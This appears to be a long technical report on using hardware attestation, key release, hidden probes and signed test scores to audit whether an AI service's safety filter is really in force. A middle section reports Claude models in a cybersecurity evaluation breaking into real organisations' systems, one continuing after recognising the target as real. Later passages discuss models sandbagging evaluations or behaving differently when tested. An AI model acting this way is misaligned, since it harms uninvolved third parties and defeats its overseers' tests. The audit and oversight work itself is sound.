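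In simulations, the measurement exposed a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, the signature exposed an altered report in all 100, and the hash exposed an altered response in all 100. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the simulations didn't include an agent that tries to break out of the wrapper. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent, which loads after the measurement, might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. They suggest limiting the private part to text, such as prompts, that can't execute anything.

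Running inside the enclave made each task 25 to 38 per cent slower:

| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to a question from the content-safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to a question from the factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

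Creating and checking a report added only about a tenth of a second. These delays are acceptable for a chatbot. The hourly cost was 18.5 times higher, at about 19 cents instead of 1 cent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. The cheaper machine was very small, so a company that already runs its filters on large servers would probably see a much smaller proportional increase.

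Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe examples, and the attestation doesn't even establish that it made those decisions. The classifier ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, an outside service. The enclave proved that the wrapper made the call, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the reply. If OpenRouter had used a different model, or answered "safe" every time, the wrapper's measurement would have been the same.

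Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust outside services. They point out that the wrapper can check a service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right one, which helps if the service is independent of the operator. If the operator hosts the classifier, the auditor should ask for the classifier to run on attested hardware too, with a record of its weights.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the agent had a tool for requesting reports, and users could ask it to attest an answer. In that version, the report covered the response but not the request, so an attested answer reading "Yes, that is safe" could have been a reply to a different question. An auditor should use the version that hashes both the request and the response, and could add a random number to each question so that the operator can't reuse an old answer and its report.

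### Releasing the model's key only to approved servers

Attested connections and attested answers both depend on someone checking the evidence and rejecting what fails. *Key release*, which the MITRE draft uses to protect weights, gives the decryption key only to servers with approved measurements, so an unapproved server cannot use the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the exchange. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

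1. The key service holds the key that decrypts the weights.
2. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the service.
3. It sends an attestation report containing a new temporary public key.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, and sends back the result, which only that TEE can decrypt.

The approved measurements would have to cover the output filter, its 0.80 settings file and the code that sends every answer through the filter. A server with the 0.99 file would then get no key and couldn't run the model. Unlike an attested connection, withholding the key protects users who never check anything.

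Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed the system to protect weights from theft and users' data from exposure. Auditing is harder because the operator may already have the weights. They are normally unencrypted when training ends, and the owner encrypts them afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy or doing the final training inside a TEE, but an auditor would have trouble confirming that no other copy survived. A company that trained its own model could load a spare copy on an unfiltered server without contacting the key service. Key release is therefore a much stronger control over a company that runs someone else's model than over one that runs its own.

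An independent party should run the key service, or at least approve changes to its release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder with a cloud administrator's account could obtain the key simply by editing that policy. In an audit, the operator's own administrators may have the same power as part of their jobs. Like any list of approved measurements, the policy also has to drop withdrawn versions promptly, because a flaw in an old one could expose the weights.

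The filter might stop after a server has received the key, while the decrypted weights are still in memory. Refusing the next key request wouldn't affect that server. The measured software would have to stop serving the model whenever the filter stops, and the auditor should check that its code does this.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025), a post accompanying the paper, describes a version that Anthropic was building. Only a small loader program, in its own isolated virtual machine, can read decrypted weights, so the rest of the server can change often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server checks TPM evidence about the loader before releasing any keys.

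Such a loader protects the weights but doesn't by itself require a safety filter. Anthropic mentioned that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. A program small enough for an auditor to review could then make every answer conditional on the classifier's approval. Anthropic was also exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the code and run independent key servers. It described all this as early research and said it was too soon to predict which features would follow.

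### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for key release called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for companies that supply a model to customers who insist on running it on their own infrastructure (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The weights stay encrypted until the customer's server meets conditions that the model's builder has signed. This arrangement suits an audit better than one where a company runs its own model, because the customer shouldn't have an unencrypted copy of the weights.

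The server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its processor, and its GPU if the conditions require it, then produce evidence that links the challenge, the measurement of the running software and an encryption key for the broker's reply. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it encrypts the key that decrypts the model weights and releases it to that server. A builder could presumably include a safety filter in the approved software, though the standard's main purpose is to protect the builder's property.

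OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much less convincing evidence because it runs the broker and the server's side in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's rules. Pogorelec points out that a builder has to test the actual hardware separately, and that even then a valid signature can't show whether someone has stolen the signing key.

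### Covering the whole fleet

Key release can help the auditor find servers missing from the operator's inventory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service. If an independent party keeps that log, the auditor can compare it with the inventory and ask the operator to explain any machine that received a key but isn't listed. The log won't show servers that run from a spare unencrypted copy, or how many requests each server handled.

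The auditor can look for unfiltered traffic more directly by using ordinary-looking accounts to send requests written to draw out answers that the filter should block. If such an answer comes back, the request probably bypassed the filter.

Suppose a share f of all traffic avoids the filter. Each probe then has a chance of 1 − f of going through the filter as it should. The chance that at least one of n probes avoids the filter is

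P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of requests bypass the component, an auditor who sends 300 probes has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding the gap. The chance falls to 26 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of requests bypass it.

| Share of traffic that avoids the filter | 100 probes | 300 probes | 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
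| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

If a small fraction f of requests goes unfiltered, the auditor needs about 3/f probes to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Small gaps can still matter in a large service. At 10 million requests a day, a gap of 0.1 per cent leaves 10,000 requests unfiltered daily, and an auditor with 300 probes would miss it about three times out of four.

The calculation assumes that probes look like ordinary traffic, so each is as likely to avoid the filter as any other request. An operator that can recognise the probes can send them all through the filter, and then no number of probes will reveal that other requests bypass it. The auditor's network address, payment card or newly opened accounts might identify the probes, and so might a run of 300 alarming questions. Asking for attestation evidence is another clue if ordinary users never do it.

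The assumption also fails if the operator exempts particular customers. If one large client sends 1 per cent of the traffic and its requests skip the filter, probes from other accounts will never take that route. To test that route, the auditor would need the client's permission to send probes through its account. More generally, the auditor should send probes from established accounts in different regions, at different times and to different products, and mix them with harmless requests.

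The formula also assumes that every probe that avoids the filter produces an answer the filter would have blocked. But the model may refuse the request, and the filter would have let the refusal through anyway. If only half the probes produce an answer that should be blocked, the 95 per cent chance falls to 78 per cent. An unblocked harmful answer could also come from an ordinary mistake by a filter that did run. The auditor can check for this by scoring the answer with a separate copy of the approved filter. If the copy gives it 0.91 and the threshold is 0.80, the approved filter should have blocked it.

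TLSLatch has a batch mode that might let an auditor combine hidden probes with attestation. The client and the attested server each record their connections as they happen, without delaying requests. Later, the client sends a list of connections with a fresh challenge, and the server confirms which ones it observed. An auditor could send the probes like any other user and ask for evidence afterwards, when the operator can no longer change where the probes went. Gu and colleagues caution that observing a connection's opening messages doesn't prove that the connection ended inside the protected machine. Asking for the evidence would also reveal which connections were the auditor's, so the next round would need new accounts.

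## Why approved code can still fail to make the system safe

Suppose hidden probes and attested connections convince the auditor that every request passes through the approved filter, with the threshold at 0.80 and nothing changed in memory. The matching hashes show that the filter on the server is identical to the one someone approved, but not how it will handle a particular request. The person who approved it may not have known that either.

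*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes the same limit for an agency that uses a language model to help score funding applications. Attestation can show which model, scoring rubric and document were used to produce a score, but not that the score was fair or scientifically sound.

### Four failures that leave the hash unchanged

The filter may have a bug. It should block any answer whose score reaches 0.80, but a programmer might have written "greater than 0.80", which would release an answer scoring exactly 0.80. More seriously, the program might release an answer unchecked whenever the scoring step takes too long. An auditor could catch either mistake by reading the source code, but comparing hashes would only confirm that every server has the same faulty code.

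A filter without bugs can still misjudge answers, as Llama Guard 3 did when it missed nearly half of the unsafe examples in the Proof-of-Guardrail tests. Even a filter that catches 90 per cent of harmful answers would let 1,000 through every day in a service that sends 10 million answers a day, if one in 1,000 is harmful. The attestation evidence would be the same whether the filter caught 99 per cent of harmful answers or none of them.

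The filter's inputs or surroundings may also differ from those in its tests. Its developers might have measured its accuracy on short answers in English, while many users ask for long answers in Welsh. Inputs can also be hostile, as when a grant applicant hides instructions to the model in white text on a white page. The signed record of the resulting score would still be valid, because the approved model did process that document. The grant design therefore cleans each document before the model reads it, records anything suspicious, and hashes both the original and the cleaned version. It still lists hidden instructions as an open problem.

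Finally, the filter may enforce the wrong rule. The example filter scores each answer separately, so a user who wants instructions for something dangerous could ask for them in ten steps, and each answer would look harmless and score about 0.30. The filter would release all ten, as its designers intended. Preventing this would require a rule that covers whole conversations.

### Test environments with an open internet connection

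Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a case in which the models' surroundings were not as expected. During tests in a third party's environment, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, searching for hidden information on a fictional company's network. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six with unauthorised access, four of which affected the same organisation.

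In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Its written reasoning identified the systems as real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and was downloaded 15 times. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise, as Fortune (2026) reports.

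Anthropic described the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes the company as saying that the models did what the evaluation asked, in most cases while mistaken about whether the environment was real.

We can only infer whether attestation would have revealed the open connection. It depends on where the network settings were and whether anything measured them. If a settings file on the test machine controlled outside connections, and IMA or a hash-checked disk covered that file, a verifier checking against the version that blocked them would have found a mismatch. But if a router or a cloud provider's firewall controlled the connection, the test machine's measurements would have been the same whether it was open or blocked.

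A misunderstanding can also put the wrong hashes on the approved list. If the people who compiled the list had believed that the tests were supposed to have internet access, they would have approved the settings that allowed it, and the check would have passed.

A direct test would have been simpler and probably more reliable. Before each run, a small program in the test environment could try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if it connected. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that test networks should block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt.

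### Certifying properties instead of bytes

Researchers have long tried to make attestation cover what software does as well as which bytes it contains. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed attesting a language virtual machine, like the kind that runs Java programs, instead of each program it runs. The verifier checks the virtual machine's hash. The virtual machine then examines each program as it loads and runs, and reports whether the program has the property the verifier asked about. They built a prototype and tried it on a file-sharing network and a distributed computing application.

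With such a system, an auditor wouldn't need a new hash for every release of the filter, but would have to trust the virtual machine to check properties correctly. The virtual machine can only check properties that a program can decide. It might establish that the filter opens no network connections of its own, but not that the filter recognises harmful answers.

*Property-based attestation* gives the decision to an outside authority. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, traces the approach to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how it works:

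1. A trusted authority decides which software configurations have a given property and supplies their measurements.
2. The server sends the verifier a signed measurement of its own configuration.
3. The verifier checks the signature and looks for the measurement among those the authority supplied.

For example, the authority might test two versions of the filter and certify that both catch at least 90 per cent of the harmful answers in an agreed test set. The operator could then switch between them without asking the auditor to study either one.

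The hardware still reports only hashes. The 90 per cent figure comes from the authority, so the auditor now depends on the authority's competence and independence, and on its willingness to withdraw the certificate when someone finds a bug. Some properties require more trust in the authority than others. Anyone with the settings file can confirm that the threshold is 0.80, but a certificate that the filter is "safe" depends on the authority's view of what counts as safe.

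*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) gives a current example from AI. A developer can send a model to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, which computes certain scores and signs the results. But the developer has to hand over the model and can't use the service to prove facts about private training data.

### Attestable Audits

A TEE can do the computing part of the authority's job by running the test and signing the score together with the model's hash. *Attestable Audits*, whose secret-model arrangement came up earlier, divides the work into three protocols:

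1. **Prepare** (optional). A TEE quantises the model and links the new hash to the original's.
2. **Audit.** A TEE runs the auditor's test in a sandbox, which keeps the test code from interfering with the software that does the measuring.
3. **Inference.** A TEE serves the audited model to users. With each answer it signs a record of the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

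A user who receives a harmful answer could take that last record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. *Attestable Audits* suggests a similar use after a crash, when the operator of a self-driving car might have to prove in court which model was driving and that it had passed its audit.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. It had to store each weight in 4 bits to fit the model into memory. The researchers sent 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions from MMLU, news articles to summarise from XSum, and users' messages from ToxicChat, some of which try to provoke toxic answers. They repeated the tests on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a GPU with the model at 16 bits. Speed is measured in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model handles.

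| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The paper's headline figure, a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, matches the cost of the 4-core machine without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and was about 110 times slower, so generating 100,000 tokens would take around 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. An auditor could put up with that for a short test, but few companies could serve users that way. GPUs with their own protection could cut the overhead to about five times, but that estimate still needs to be confirmed on a working system.

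The enclave doesn't seem to have made the model less accurate. The same 4-bit model scored between 48.6 and 52.6 per cent on the three processor set-ups, and the paper attributes the differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. The GPU ran a more precise version with a different prompt-length limit, which could account for its higher score.

The published protocol needs one correction before anyone relies on it. According to the text, the signature binds the result to the model and the test, but the printed audit steps sign only the hashes of the model and the test. If a developer followed those steps literally, someone could publish a better score next to a valid signature. The auditor should confirm that the signed data includes the score.

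Parties that distrust one chip manufacturer can run the same audit on another manufacturer's TEE and compare the results. This makes it harder to present a false score as real, but the model or the auditor's secret questions could leak from each additional TEE.

### Laminator and PAL\*M

Developers often publish a *model card*, a short document about how they trained a model, what it is for and how it scored. A dishonest developer can invent the entries. Duddu and colleagues built Laminator, which uses Intel SGX to produce signed evidence for the entries. Laminator has separate measured programs for describing a dataset, training a model, testing it and answering a query. The verifier keeps a list of which program may support which kind of claim, so a signature from the program that counts men and women in a dataset can't support a claim about accuracy.

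As in property-based attestation, an outside authority still has to certify that each measuring program computes what it is supposed to and that the test data suits the purpose. Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the hardware's signatures with certificates from trusted organisations. They also state that attestation guarantees which computations were done, not that they were correct. For instance, it can confirm that a developer trained a model with a particular privacy technique, but not that the implementation protects privacy.

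Laminator's test models had at most 14.7 million weights and ran on ordinary processors. PAL\*M, from a team that shares several members with Laminator's, handles models with up to 8 billion weights by combining Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It signs the operation, a challenge, and the hashes of all inputs and outputs. For a test, those hashes cover the model, its tokeniser (which splits text into tokens), the questions and the score. The evidence includes the GPU's own attestation.

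Large training datasets create a problem for this kind of signature. They often stay on an ordinary disk, outside the TEE, and the training software reads their records in random order. The operator could change a record after the TEE had hashed the dataset but before the training software read it. Hashing each record as the software reads it would prevent that, but with an ordinary running hash, every new order would give a different result. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes instead:

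dataset hash = h(record 1 || 1) × h(record 2 || 2) × … mod q

Here q is a very large prime number, and the number after each record is its position in the dataset. In a small example, q is 101 and the three factors are 5, 8 and 11. Their product is 440, which leaves a remainder of 36 when divided by 101, whatever order the software reads the records in. If the operator swaps the second record for one whose factor is 9, the remainder becomes 91. Including the position reveals when an operator returns a genuine record from the wrong place.

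The extra time varies widely by task. The percentages below compare running times with and without the measuring and signing, on machines that already use a TEE.

| Task | Laminator | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a dataset | 0.4–2% | Under 0.1% from memory, 74% from disk |
| Training | Up to 0.3% | Under 0.1% from memory, 6% from disk |
| Testing accuracy | Up to 0.4% | 0.1–13% |
| Answering a single query | 40–3,955% | 84–198% |
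| Chat session of 50 prompts | Not tested | 4–13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11 per cent for common operations, but two of their results are slightly higher, at 11.24 and 11.39 per cent. They calculated these two figures as shares of the total running time. Both are about 13 per cent when calculated as increases over the running time without attestation.

Attestation slows single queries a lot because its fixed steps take a long time compared with answering the query. In PAL\*M, hashing the models took longer than answering in some tests. Laminator's largest percentage increase in time comes from a tiny model that answered in less than a millisecond, while the signature took about 29 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the TEE create a signing key, attesting that key once, and using it to sign every later answer. By their timings, this reduces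 the increase to between 17 and 117 per cent.

Both systems are therefore practical for testing a model, and signing single answers is feasible if the TEE hashes the model once and reuses a key. Cryptographic proofs could serve some of the same purposes without trusted hardware, but Asokan cites a time of about 13 minutes to prove one language-model inference.

### What a signed score leaves open

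If the hardware and its keys are sound, the signed result proves that the model with this hash got this score on this test. Its value as evidence of safety depends first on the test. ToxicChat contains few attempts to talk a model out of its rules. *Attestable Audits* reports a rate of 1.78 per cent, which would be about nine messages in a sample of 500. The enclave's 2.4 per cent toxicity rate represents only 12 answers, so the true rate for similar messages could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 4 per cent. Another AI model decided which answers were toxic, so its mistakes also affect the score.

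The wording of a test also affects the result. The GPU version got 58.9 per cent on MMLU, but the published figure for the model is 66.7 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt. The hash of the test code can show which wording the auditor used, as long as the code contains it, but not which wording measures the model better.

Developers can prepare for a public benchmark by training on its questions. The audit protocol helps by letting the auditor keep the questions secret, but all three benchmarks in the prototype were public. Laminator has another weakness because the developer runs the test. A developer could try a dozen datasets and show the auditor only the best signed score. The auditor should choose the dataset in advance and require its result, whether good or bad.

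The developer may also test a different version of the model from the one it serves. *Attestable Audits* proposes testing a quantised version, as a valid approximation of the full model, and then serving the full one. The researchers found some support for this in a separate comparison. Counting only readable responses, a 4-bit model answered 56.2 per cent of MMLU questions correctly and an 8-bit model 57.5 per cent. On ToxicChat, the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. These counts are too small to rule out a difference that would matter to a service with millions of users, and versions with similar MMLU scores might still refuse different requests.

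It is safer to test the exact version that users will get. PAL\*M makes this more practical, since it can attest to the quantisation and then to a test of the quantised model on a GPU.

For the output filter, the auditor would also have to test the model and filter together, because a benchmark run on the model alone doesn't show whether the filter catches what the model gets wrong. The TEE would need to load the model, the filter and the 0.80 settings file, run harmful requests through the whole system, and sign the number of harmful answers that got past the filter along with the hashes of all three. Changing the threshold to 0.99 would then produce a combination of hashes with no signed score.

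Even a good test of the right version can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Attestable Audits* cites research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. A model might also refuse harmful requests during a test and comply with them afterwards. The same weights produce the behaviour during and after the test, so the hash doesn't change. Some tests are also easy to recognise. The prototype's MMLU prompt ordered the model, in capital letters, to reply with a single letter, which few real users would do.

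The incidents Anthropic disclosed suggest that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does. The internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, but Opus 4.7 did not. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, so the incidents are not evidence of deliberate deception. They are still a reason to doubt that a model's score on an obvious test predicts how it will behave in ordinary use.

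Hidden probes of the live service can also reveal such a difference. Suppose the model and filter together stop 98 per cent of harmful answers in the signed test, but only 80 per cent in several hundred probes. The signed score would still be genuine, but the auditor should not use it to predict what share of harmful answers the live service will stop.

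## How an auditor turns attestations into findings

An auditor who has quotes, a signed test score and the results of several hundred probes still has to decide what to write about the filter. Auditing standards offer general rules for weighing such evidence. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, auditors consider how relevant the evidence is to the claim and how reliable it is. Evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that auditors obtain themselves ranks above evidence from staff, and documents rank above interviews.

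Quotes don't fit neatly on that scale, because they come from the operator's servers over the operator's network, but the operator has no ordinary way to alter them. The closest equivalent in financial auditing is probably the letter an auditor sends directly to a client's bank to confirm a balance, because the client could doctor its own copy of the statement. The auditor's nonce serves a similar purpose. But a bank keeps its own accounts, whereas a TPM signs measurements that the operator's software sent it, so a quote is very good evidence of what a register held but weaker evidence of what the server loaded.

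### Design and operation

Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The filter is well designed if it would catch most harmful answers whenever it ran as described, and it operated effectively if it ran that way throughout the audit period. SOC 2 reports, which American accountants write about the controls of cloud companies and other service providers, therefore come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period, often six months or a year.

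A single quote can support only a statement about one server at one time. To make a statement about a whole quarter, the auditor needs a series of quotes and other evidence that the filter kept running.

| Evidence | Source | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with an engineer | Operator | Learning who can change the threshold, or whether an emergency switch bypasses the filter | The engineer may be mistaken or reluctant to talk |
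| Screenshots and ordinary logs | Operator | Finding outages and changes to follow up | Anyone with access can alter them |
| Pass from the operator's own verifier | Operator | Finding servers that the operator already knows are faulty | The operator chose the approved list |
| Quote with the auditor's nonce | TPM, through the operator's software | Showing what a server has loaded since its last restart | A stopped filter leaves no trace |
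| Site inspection | Auditor | Matching keys to machines and looking for tampering | It covers one visit and usually a sample |
| Probes and filter tests | Auditor | Observing what the service and the filter do | Rare failures may not appear |

Interviews rank low for reliability, but an auditor may learn from one that the filter fetches its threshold over the network, which would make the hash of the settings file much less relevant.

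### Writing the claim and counting the machines

Suppose the operator runs a public chatbot on 1,000 servers, and the audit covers 1 July to 30 September 2026. "The filter is in force" is too vague to test. A better claim is "On every server that ran the chatbot's model during the audit period, version 3.2 of the filter, with its threshold at 0.80, scored each answer before the user received it." The auditor and the operator should also agree on how much interruption to allow, since a single crash would otherwise make the claim false.

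The auditor needs more than the operator's list of servers, because a server missing from the list would never receive a challenge. The auditor could compare the list with the manufacturer's delivery records or the records of the company that hosts the machines. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) recommends showing customers verified hardware serial numbers, so they can confirm that the machine they were promised is the one doing their work.

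Suppose the host's records show 1,012 machines, twelve more than are on the list. Ten of the twelve only store files, but the other two run the model, and staff explain that someone forgot to add them to the list after a repair. The auditor can report that omission before requesting any quotes.

Users may also reach the same model by several routes, such as a website and an interface for business customers. In their MITRE draft, Spina and colleagues require operators to document each network path when protection differs between paths, and recommend judging each path separately. The claim should therefore name the routes it covers.

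### Collecting the quotes

The auditor generates the nonces on their own equipment and requests a quote from each server every hour. Over 92 days, this produces 2,208 quotes per server, or 2,208,000 for the 1,000 servers on the list.

An auditor who can't stay connected all quarter could use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. Software on each server computes the nonce from the latest number, so the TPM must have signed the quote after that number came out. The software then sends a hash of the quote to a public log, whose timestamp gives the latest possible time of signing. If the nonce uses the number published at noon and the log entry is from 12:01, the TPM signed during that minute. But the operator would know when each quote was due, so the auditor should also send some unannounced challenges.

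The auditor should get the root certificates and revocation lists directly from the manufacturer and keep dated copies, because the manufacturer may revoke a key in October that was valid in July.

The auditor next establishes the reference values by opening the settings file, confirming the 0.80 setting, hashing the file, and rebuilding the filter from source. The Trusted Computing Group says a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something real, such as an audit. The audit file should therefore record who examined the code behind each hash, and when. The group also suggests that a software vendor could undergo one vetted audit that all cloud customers rely on. That would save work on the kernel, but an auditor would probably still want to read the filter's code, since the claim depends on it.

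### Following up exceptions and gaps

A program can then check the certificates, signatures and nonces, replay the logs and compare the measurements with the approved list. Suppose it gives these results:

| Result | Quotes | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2,204,880 | The measurements match the approved list |
| Failed verification | 120 | Each server passed on a second attempt |
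| Failed appraisal | 600 | On 14 August, 25 servers loaded a settings file with the threshold at 0.99 |
| No reply | 2,400 | Some servers were offline for maintenance |

The 120 verification failures could be harmless, since a quote taken while the kernel is adding a log entry may not match the log. The auditor should still see evidence that this explains a sample of the failures. Staff may be inclined to dismiss such failures. The Trusted Computing Group notes that one bad attestation signal can lead an operator to wrongly condemn AI hardware worth millions, and that operators can act confidently on failures only once nearly all of them reflect real problems.

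The 600 appraisal failures matter much more. They come from 25 servers that failed every hourly check for a day. If the chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, spread evenly across servers, each server gives 10,000, so the wrong threshold may have applied to as many as 250,000 answers. The number could be lower because IMA keeps the bad entry until the server restarts, so the quotes would have kept failing after someone corrected the file. The operator's change records might show when the file was corrected.

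Missing quotes are less of a problem if the server didn't restart during the gap. The registers keep their earlier entries, so the next quote also covers what the server loaded while it was out of contact. If that quote passes and the reset count hasn't changed, the server loaded no unapproved file that its IMA policy covers. Suppose later quotes cover 2,000 of the 2,400 missing ones in this way. The other 400 fall in gaps that include a restart, which erased the earlier record. The auditor should report these as roughly 400 server-hours without evidence, not count them as passes.

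Repairing or replacing a failed machine can also destroy evidence. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing it with a fresh deployment instead of repairing it in place. That is sensible for security, but the operator should first save the quote and logs that show why the machine failed.

### Testing the filter and combining the evidence

The auditor also runs a separate copy of the approved filter on 1,000 harmful answers chosen for the audit. If the filter catches 870, its true catch rate for similar answers is probably between 85 and 89 per cent. Finally, the auditor sends 300 hidden probes to the live service and finds no bypass. That many probes would probably reveal a bypass affecting 1 per cent of ordinary traffic.

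Each of the six claims from the start of the audit needs a different mixture of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence from hardware | What the auditor still has to trust | Extra test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Certificates and credential activation | The manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys | Match keys to machines on site |
| The server loaded the approved program | A quote and replayed logs | The first measuring code, the kernel and IMA | Rebuild the filter from source |
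| It loaded the approved settings | An entry for the settings file, or a hash-checked disk that contains it | The same software, and the rule that selects the file | Look for released answers that score between 0.80 and 0.99 |
| Both stayed unchanged | Repeated quotes, reset counts and runtime checks | The monitor, and data in memory that it doesn't check | Unannounced checks |
| Requests and answers passed through the filter | Attested connections or answers | The secrecy of the connection's key, and the client that checks it | Hidden probes on every route |
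| The filter works | A signed test score | The choice of test, and the model behaving the same way outside it | The auditor's own test, and probes |

An auditor can supplement attestation by testing the filter's settings, running released answers through a copy of the approved filter. If the copy blocks an answer, that is evidence of a wrong threshold or a bypass, even if the attestation quotes passed.

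### Two ways to word the result

A sound finding on this evidence might read:

> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, the auditor requested 2,208,000 quotes from the 1,000 servers on the operator's list. In 99.9 per cent of cases, the TPM reported measurements that matched filter version 3.2 and the settings file with the threshold at 0.80. On 14 August, 25 servers loaded a file with the threshold at 0.99, which may have affected up to 250,000 answers. For roughly 400 server-hours, the auditor has no evidence of what the servers had loaded. Two servers that were not on the list also ran the model, and the auditor did not test them. None of 300 hidden probes revealed an unfiltered answer. In a separate test, the filter caught 87 per cent of harmful answers. Quotes do not show whether the filter kept running, so the auditor relied on the operator's logs for this. The findings assume that the manufacturer's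 keys are secret and that nobody tampered with the hardware.

This version overclaims:

> Hardware attestation proves that the safety filter protected every user throughout the quarter.

The auditor never tested two of the servers, and 25 others had the wrong threshold for up to a day. The filter also missed 13 per cent of the harmful answers in the test, so the word "protected" is too strong even for users whose answers went through it. The word "proves" leaves out the assumptions about keys and tampering, which a reader needs to know because the operator physically controls the machines.

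*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* describes a design in which each funding application gets a signed record of the model, rubric and document behind its score. An appeal board could use this record to confirm that the agency applied the declared rubric to the right document. A human panel makes the final funding decision, so the record is evidence of the model's advice but doesn't show whether the panel was right to follow it.

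Assurance standards also require the auditor to state a degree of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to give an opinion on whether the claim is correct. *Limited assurance* requires less work, and the auditor reports only whether anything suggests that the claim is wrong. In this example the auditor would probably have to qualify the conclusion at either level, because the claim covered every server and some failed.

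### Signed assertions between visits

The finding covers the period up to 30 September, and the operator could change the threshold the next day. To cover the time between visits, Spina and colleagues propose signed control assertions. When the evidence satisfies a control from a recognised standard, such as the US government's NIST 800-53 catalogue, server-side software signs a short statement containing the control's identifier, the evidence, the time and the counter from the current report.

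These assertions should expire before their evidence goes out of date. If reports arrive every 60 seconds, each assertion should last only minutes, whereas a company might display an ordinary compliance certificate for a year. A failed check also immediately cancels every outstanding assertion for that server.

The scheme covers only controls that a machine can verify, so a human auditor must still assess staff training and incident response plans. Spina and colleagues call it a methodology, not a certification. They plan to work with compliance assessors to develop the links between evidence and particular controls in a companion document.

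### The lying publisher

Cancelling an assertion works only if the people relying on it hear about the failure. In the MITRE draft, a program called the *publisher* sends the results to them. If someone compromises it, the publisher could hide a failure, send an old pass again or alter the evidence. Spina and colleagues call this the "lying publisher problem" and propose three defences:

- The publisher forwards evidence signed inside the TEE, with keys that the publisher doesn't have.
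- Recipients stop trusting the server if no signed message arrives within a set time.
- The results also go into a public, append-only log, so that a recipient can compare the two versions.

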